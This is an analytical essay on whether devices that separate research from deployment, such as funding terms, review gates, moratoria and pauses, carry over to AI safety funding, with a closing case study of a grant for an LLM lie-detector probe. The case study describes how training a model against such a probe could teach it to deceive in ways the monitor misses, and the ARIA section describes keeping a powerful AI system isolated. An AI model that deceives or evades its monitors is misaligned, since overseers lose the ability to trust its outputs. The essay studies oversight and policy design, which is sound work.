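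## Which separation devices carry over to AI safety funding

Funding terms, review gates, moratoria and funding pauses all depend on conditions that other fields at least partly meet. A funder's terms constrain researchers who can't easily find other money. Separation is easier if the researcher and the user are different people, because a result then has to pass from one to the other. A ban on use works only if outsiders can see the banned act, and a review needs time between a result and its use.

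| Field | Do the funders who set terms control most of the money? | Is the user someone other than the researcher? | Is use a separate, visible act? | Is there time to review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric aerosol injection | About half has been public, but private money is growing | Usually | Yes, at any scale that would cool the planet | Years |
| Dangerous pathogens | Mostly, in the United States | Usually | The danger can begin with the experiment | Months, if review comes first |
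| Heritable genome editing | No | Not always, since He Jiankui was both | A pregnancy is a separate act but easy to hide | Years |
| AI safety techniques | No | Often not | Often not, because use can begin inside a company | Sometimes only days |

AI research done by companies does badly on every condition. A university team with a public grant is in a more familiar position because it has no AI product to sell. The devices may therefore work for part of the field, but that part has little of the money. The three funding programmes discussed below total about $155 million over several years. The critic who blamed RLHF for speeding up AI put total investment in the industry at $200 billion or more in 2023 alone.

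### What the funding calls ask for

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The funders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which are also likely to use the results.

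UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical outputs and a team able to deliver. None covers whether a technique would also make AI systems more capable. Under practical outputs, applicants should consider how their work fits what industry or regulators need to develop or deploy AI safely. The project also offers venture capital to "accelerate commercial alignment solutions". An applicant with a company waiting to adopt the technique would probably score better for it. In ARIA's cooling programme, by contrast, the oversight committee treated a team's hopes of deployment as a reason for caution.

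The terms on ownership and publication are loose. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that grantees own what they invent, but the project receives a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. The funders decide case by case whether a team may publish or commercialise its results, and venture investors may want to keep some results confidential. Each applicant works with a sponsor from UK AISI, who cannot sit on the final panel because they might favour the proposal. This rule does not affect what happens to the results.

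*Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced OpenAI's grant of $7.5 million to the project, about a fifth of the total, and said the money did not influence the selection. UK AISI's guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, but OpenAI's statement is still plausible because its grant paid for proposals that experts had already reviewed. Under the same rules, a company that joined a future round at the start could favour techniques it wanted to use.

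One of the project's purposes is to increase the use of AI. The UK government said at the launch that a lack of trust is one of the largest barriers to adopting AI, and that solving alignment would remove it.

A larger call, *Request for Proposals* (2025) from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The detailed guide (Open Philanthropy, 2025) sets eligibility criteria for many of the areas, mainly about scientific quality. For example, researchers who propose a new way to monitor a model must compare it with the best existing methods. The guide sets no conditions on publication or use.

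The guide accepts that some of the work will make models more capable. One of the areas it prioritises is using knowledge of a model's internal workings, including to find the limits of what the model can do. The guide notes that strong versions of this could serve as "post-training capability augmentation", perhaps by removing parts of the model that only add noise. Evaluators need such a method to avoid underestimating dangerous models, but a company could also use it to improve the models it sells.

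One of Open Philanthropy's criteria does deal with commercial incentives. Applicants who want to train models to do more of their reasoning in readable text must go beyond what companies already have reason to do. Open Philanthropy could extend this condition to other areas. That would keep charitable money away from work that a company would have paid for anyway, though it wouldn't prevent anyone from using the results.

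### ARIA's terms for AI and for cooling

ARIA has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, about the same size as its cooling programme. It aims to let people benefit from an AI system that would be too dangerous to deploy directly. Its intended workflow, which the April call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), sets out, has four main steps:

1. Experts, helped by AI assistants, write a mathematical model of something such as an electricity network, along with a precise statement of what counts as safe.
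2. A powerful AI system, kept in isolation, designs a controller for the network and a proof that the controller meets the safety statement.
3. A separate program checks the proof.
4. The operator uses only the controller, which hands over to a more cautious backup if a safety check fails.

The narrow product leaves the secure facility while the general system stays inside, so the separation is built into the engineering. The proof applies to the mathematical model, so it protects people only as far as the model describes the real network.

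ARIA planned to give £18 million to one organisation for the machine-learning part of this. Its terms differ from those of the cooling programme on nearly every point:

| | Climate cooling | Safeguarded AI, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | ARIA will not fund it | Other teams in the programme were to deliver deployable products or real pilots by the end of 2027 |
| Results | Teams publish all experimental data | The organisation works in secrecy and reviews each release |
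| Patents | Free licences for research | No set terms; applicants propose their own |
| Recipient | Open to researchers worldwide | One British non-profit; no companies, and no universities hosting the work directly |
| Oversight | An outside committee advises ARIA on each outdoor experiment | The organisation's own board must ensure that development, deployment and release serve humanity |

Critics of the cooling programme fear deployment itself, so ARIA excludes it and publishes the evidence, whereas with AI, ARIA wants deployment but fears that the wrong people will get hold of the technology. In its April call, ARIA describes the work as potentially dual-use and requires a process for reviewing any release of papers, software access, commercial licences or the model itself. A separate team would have looked for faults in how the organisation decided whether to deploy, release or publish.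 In another call, ARIA asked for research on how public input could govern the development and deployment of these systems.

The June call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), excludes companies because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. An AI company could still set up an affiliated non-profit that shared its brand, staff, money and licences, as long as the two had separate boards and legal structures. The call presents this as a way for the company to expand its market into critical infrastructure. The exclusion would therefore have kept shareholders from making the decisions directly while still allowing research to be tied to commercial use.

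The call also does little to slow AI development. It asks applicants how they would use increasingly automated AI research to work faster.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now says that ARIA cancelled this part of the programme "as part of a strategic pivot". The terms are a useful model for other funders, but they have not been shown to work.

### Funding terms and funding pauses

A clause against deployment would have little effect in most university grants. The team would have no product in which to deploy the technique, and an AI company that read the paper could use the technique without being bound by the clause. Funders can achieve more with terms on what grantees control, such as how they store a dangerous model, whether they publish an attack method, and what conditions they attach to a licence.

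Funding pauses would carry over less well to AI safety. NIH could halt pathogen experiments in 2014 because it paid for most of them. If UK AISI stopped paying for alignment research, more than 60 projects would lose funding while AI companies' own teams carried on. The pause would mainly remove the researchers with the least reason to favour deployment. UK AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. That gap would probably not slow the development of commercial models.

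Companies can pause their own work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, because each controls its own computers. To have a similar power, an outsider would need to control something the companies can't easily replace. Computing power is the obvious candidate, so a government that regulated chips or large data centres would be in a better position than any research funder.

### Review gates and outside evaluators

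A review gate has to apply at a clear step, and AI development has several, such as when a company starts a training run, lets its staff use the model, or releases it to customers. But the work between those steps moves quickly. Anthropic's automated researchers needed only 60 hours to make large improvements to one model's behaviour. The American board for pathogen research aims to answer within 90 days, which is long enough for 36 such experiments in a row. Reviewers could not keep up if they had to approve every technique, but they could more easily review each new model or each large increase in what a model is allowed to do without supervision.

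They would also have to be independent of the company and still know what was happening inside it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and called for coordination between companies and between countries. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord that covers internal controls and external auditors.

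The best evidence for embedded evaluators is the pilot study in which METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. The two groups had not verified the company's fixes, but an evaluator with permanent access could check them.

Evaluators can have access to a company's work without having authority over it. ARIA's oversight committee can at least embarrass ARIA, because ARIA has to publish the committee's advice. A company could use a confidentiality agreement to deny its evaluators even that power. To act as a gate, evaluators would need the right to report serious objections to somebody outside the company, and the company would have to agree in advance what work would stop while it answered those objections. They would also need an income that did not depend on the company inviting them back.

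### Prohibitions and pledges

A moratorium on AI development would not depend on who paid for the research. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lead to modern AI. Neither the United States nor China has adopted the ban.

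The statement has the same weakness as the 2015 statement on genome editing, since it sets conditions without naming anyone to judge them. It would also be harder to apply. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is a clear event, but no single training run is obviously the one that produces superintelligence, and a company might realise only afterwards that one of its runs had done so. Governments could use a measurable substitute, such as the computing power used in a training run, much as Parson and Keith used radiative forcing. They would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to build more capable systems with less computing power.

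The condition about scientific consensus raises a version of Robock's problem. Researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but some evidence about superintelligence may be available only to somebody who has built it. People who sign the statement could accept this and conclude that the prohibition should last indefinitely. A company that expected to meet the condition one day would read it very differently.

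Anthropic made a more precise pledge in 2023, promising to stop training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. This conditional moratorium applied only to Anthropic, which could rewrite it. The version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, but it would publish risk reports and plans for improving safety.

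Anthropic's argument has some force. If a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may end up with the most powerful system. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when they seldom have a significant lead. The change is good evidence that a pledge lasts only as long as the people who made it find the sacrifice acceptable. Even after the change, Anthropic suspended some of its higher-risk training that summer. A company may stop for reasons it never promised to act on, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so.

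### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for building the means to slow AI development, but did not commit anyone to using them. ARIA's position on cooling the planet is much the same. For AI, the means might include ways to verify how companies use their chips, or an agreed procedure for halting large training runs in several countries at once.

The simple slippery slope argument against building a brake on AI would be that building it leads to using it, and that using it would be wrong. People who expect AI to cure diseases soon might agree that using it would be wrong. But many others think a slowdown might be right in some circumstances, so they would not object to building a brake just because it leads to a slowdown.

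Institutional momentum is also likely to be weaker here than with stratospheric aerosol injection, because the richest interested parties are the AI companies, and most of them would lose money if anyone used the brake. An agency set up to inspect chips might want to justify its budget, but it would face far stronger lobbying against using the brake. The more realistic danger is that governments build the brake and then fail to use it when they should. Companies might even take greater risks because they expect somebody to stop them in time, a form of moral hazard.

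Andow's precautionary version fits better. A government that could switch off other people's computers might use that power to cripple a foreign rival or favour a domestic company, whatever the evidence about safety. Asteroid deflection poses a similar problem and has a partly similar solution. Counting chips and reporting large training runs would give governments information, as a telescope survey does, and would do much less harm in the wrong hands than a remote switch. Governments could set up those measures first. Before anyone built the switch, they could agree who may use it, on what evidence, and when a slowdown would end unless renewed.

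Leaving out a commitment makes the letter easier to sign but postpones the hardest decision. Anthropic's experience suggests that a firm commitment might not have lasted, but with one, companies would still have known in advance what kind of evidence would lead to a slowdown.

### When separation does harm

The main objection to separating research from deployment in AI is that many safety techniques reduce risk only if somebody deploys them. If nobody deploys SAI, no particles go into the stratosphere, but a company that doesn't deploy a better monitor for an AI system will usually run the system anyway with a worse one. OpenAI thinks its product safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It also argues that safety work must be "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". OpenAI has an obvious interest in making this argument, though it may still be right.

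A technique may still raise the total risk if it persuades people to use AI much more. Suppose that harm is proportional to use, that a technique removes a share r of the harm from each use, and that it increases use by a share g. Total harm is then multiplied by:

(1 − r) × (1 + g)

If r is the share of harm per use that the technique removes and g is the proportional increase in use, the technique reduces total harm only if g is less than r / (1 − r). If it removes half the harm, use would have to more than double to increase total harm. If it removes only a tenth, an increase in use of about 11 per cent cancels the benefit. This matters because the British government hopes alignment research will increase adoption, which is good if the techniques work well but a problem if they mainly make customers feel safer.

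The formula leaves out the benefits of using AI. It also fits everyday harms better than a single catastrophe, which might depend on one very capable model rather than on the number of users. For that kind of risk, the important question is whether the technique leads a company to build or release a model it would otherwise have held back.

The objection is strongest for monitors, safeguards and training methods that make a model behave better. It is much weaker for research that works by producing something dangerous, such as a model trained to deceive or a new way to draw out a model's hacking ability. Researchers can learn from these without putting them into a product, so strict terms on storage and publication would sacrifice little safety.

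### A grant for a lie detector

Open Philanthropy was especially interested in an accurate "lie detector for LLMs" (large language models). Such a detector is a good test case because it would both improve safety and help companies sell products.

Suppose a university team applies for £450,000 to build a lie detector for a language model. The researchers ask the model many questions whose answers they know, and record the numbers inside it as it replies truthfully or falsely. They then train a small program, called a probe, to recognise the internal patterns that accompany falsehoods. When the model later answers a real question, a high score from the probe raises an alarm. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that, as far as it knew, such methods had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight.

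Suppose also that a company's chatbot gives a million answers a day, 1 per cent of them deceptive. A probe that catches 90 per cent of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones would flag 9,000 deceptive answers and 49,500 honest ones a day. A person could not read them all, but the company could have the chatbot answer again whenever the probe flagged an answer. Customers would receive fewer deceptive answers, and the company would have a better product.

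The company might also use the probe in training, by penalising the model whenever the alarm sounded. This might make the model more honest, or it might teach the model to deceive in ways that the probe misses, so that the alarms stopped while the deception continued. If the probe removed 90 per cent of the harm, use could grow almost tenfold before total harm rose. If it removed only 10 per cent, and the company doubled the chatbot's use because the alarms had stopped, total harm would rise by 80 per cent.

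**Funding terms.** A ban on deployment would stop the team from testing the probe on real conversations to find out whether it works outside the laboratory. The university also couldn't reliably keep the technique from companies, because the Alignment Project's terms let the project pass on its own licence. The funder would do better to require the team to publish the probe's error rates and keep some of its test questions secret. It could also require in every licence, including its own, that anyone who trains a model against the probe check the result with a different probe. A company that copied the method from the published paper might be able to ignore this requirement.

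To put a review gate between the laboratory and the company's live product, the funder would need to hold the review before the team publishes its method, because after publication the company doesn't have to wait for an answer. The reviewers could ask whether a rival team had fooled the probe and whether it still worked on the company's newest model. The review would also need to be short, since delay leaves the chatbot without a detector. The project could go ahead by default if the reviewers had not objected within 30 days.

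**A moratorium.** If governments banned the probe until it could catch 99 per cent of deceptive answers, the chatbot's users would receive about 270,000 deceptive answers each month that the existing version could have caught. A ban limited to training models against the probe would make more sense, because it would preserve the probe's value as a check. Such training happens entirely inside the company, so enforcing the ban would require someone to inspect the training records. An embedded evaluator could do this, but a funder or a foreign government could not.

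**A funding pause.** If a worried funder stopped paying, the university team would break up and the company's own researchers would continue with the published method. The public would lose the only people who can measure how often the probe fails and have no product to protect. The funder could instead stop paying for improvements to the probe and spend the rest of the grant on trying to fool it.
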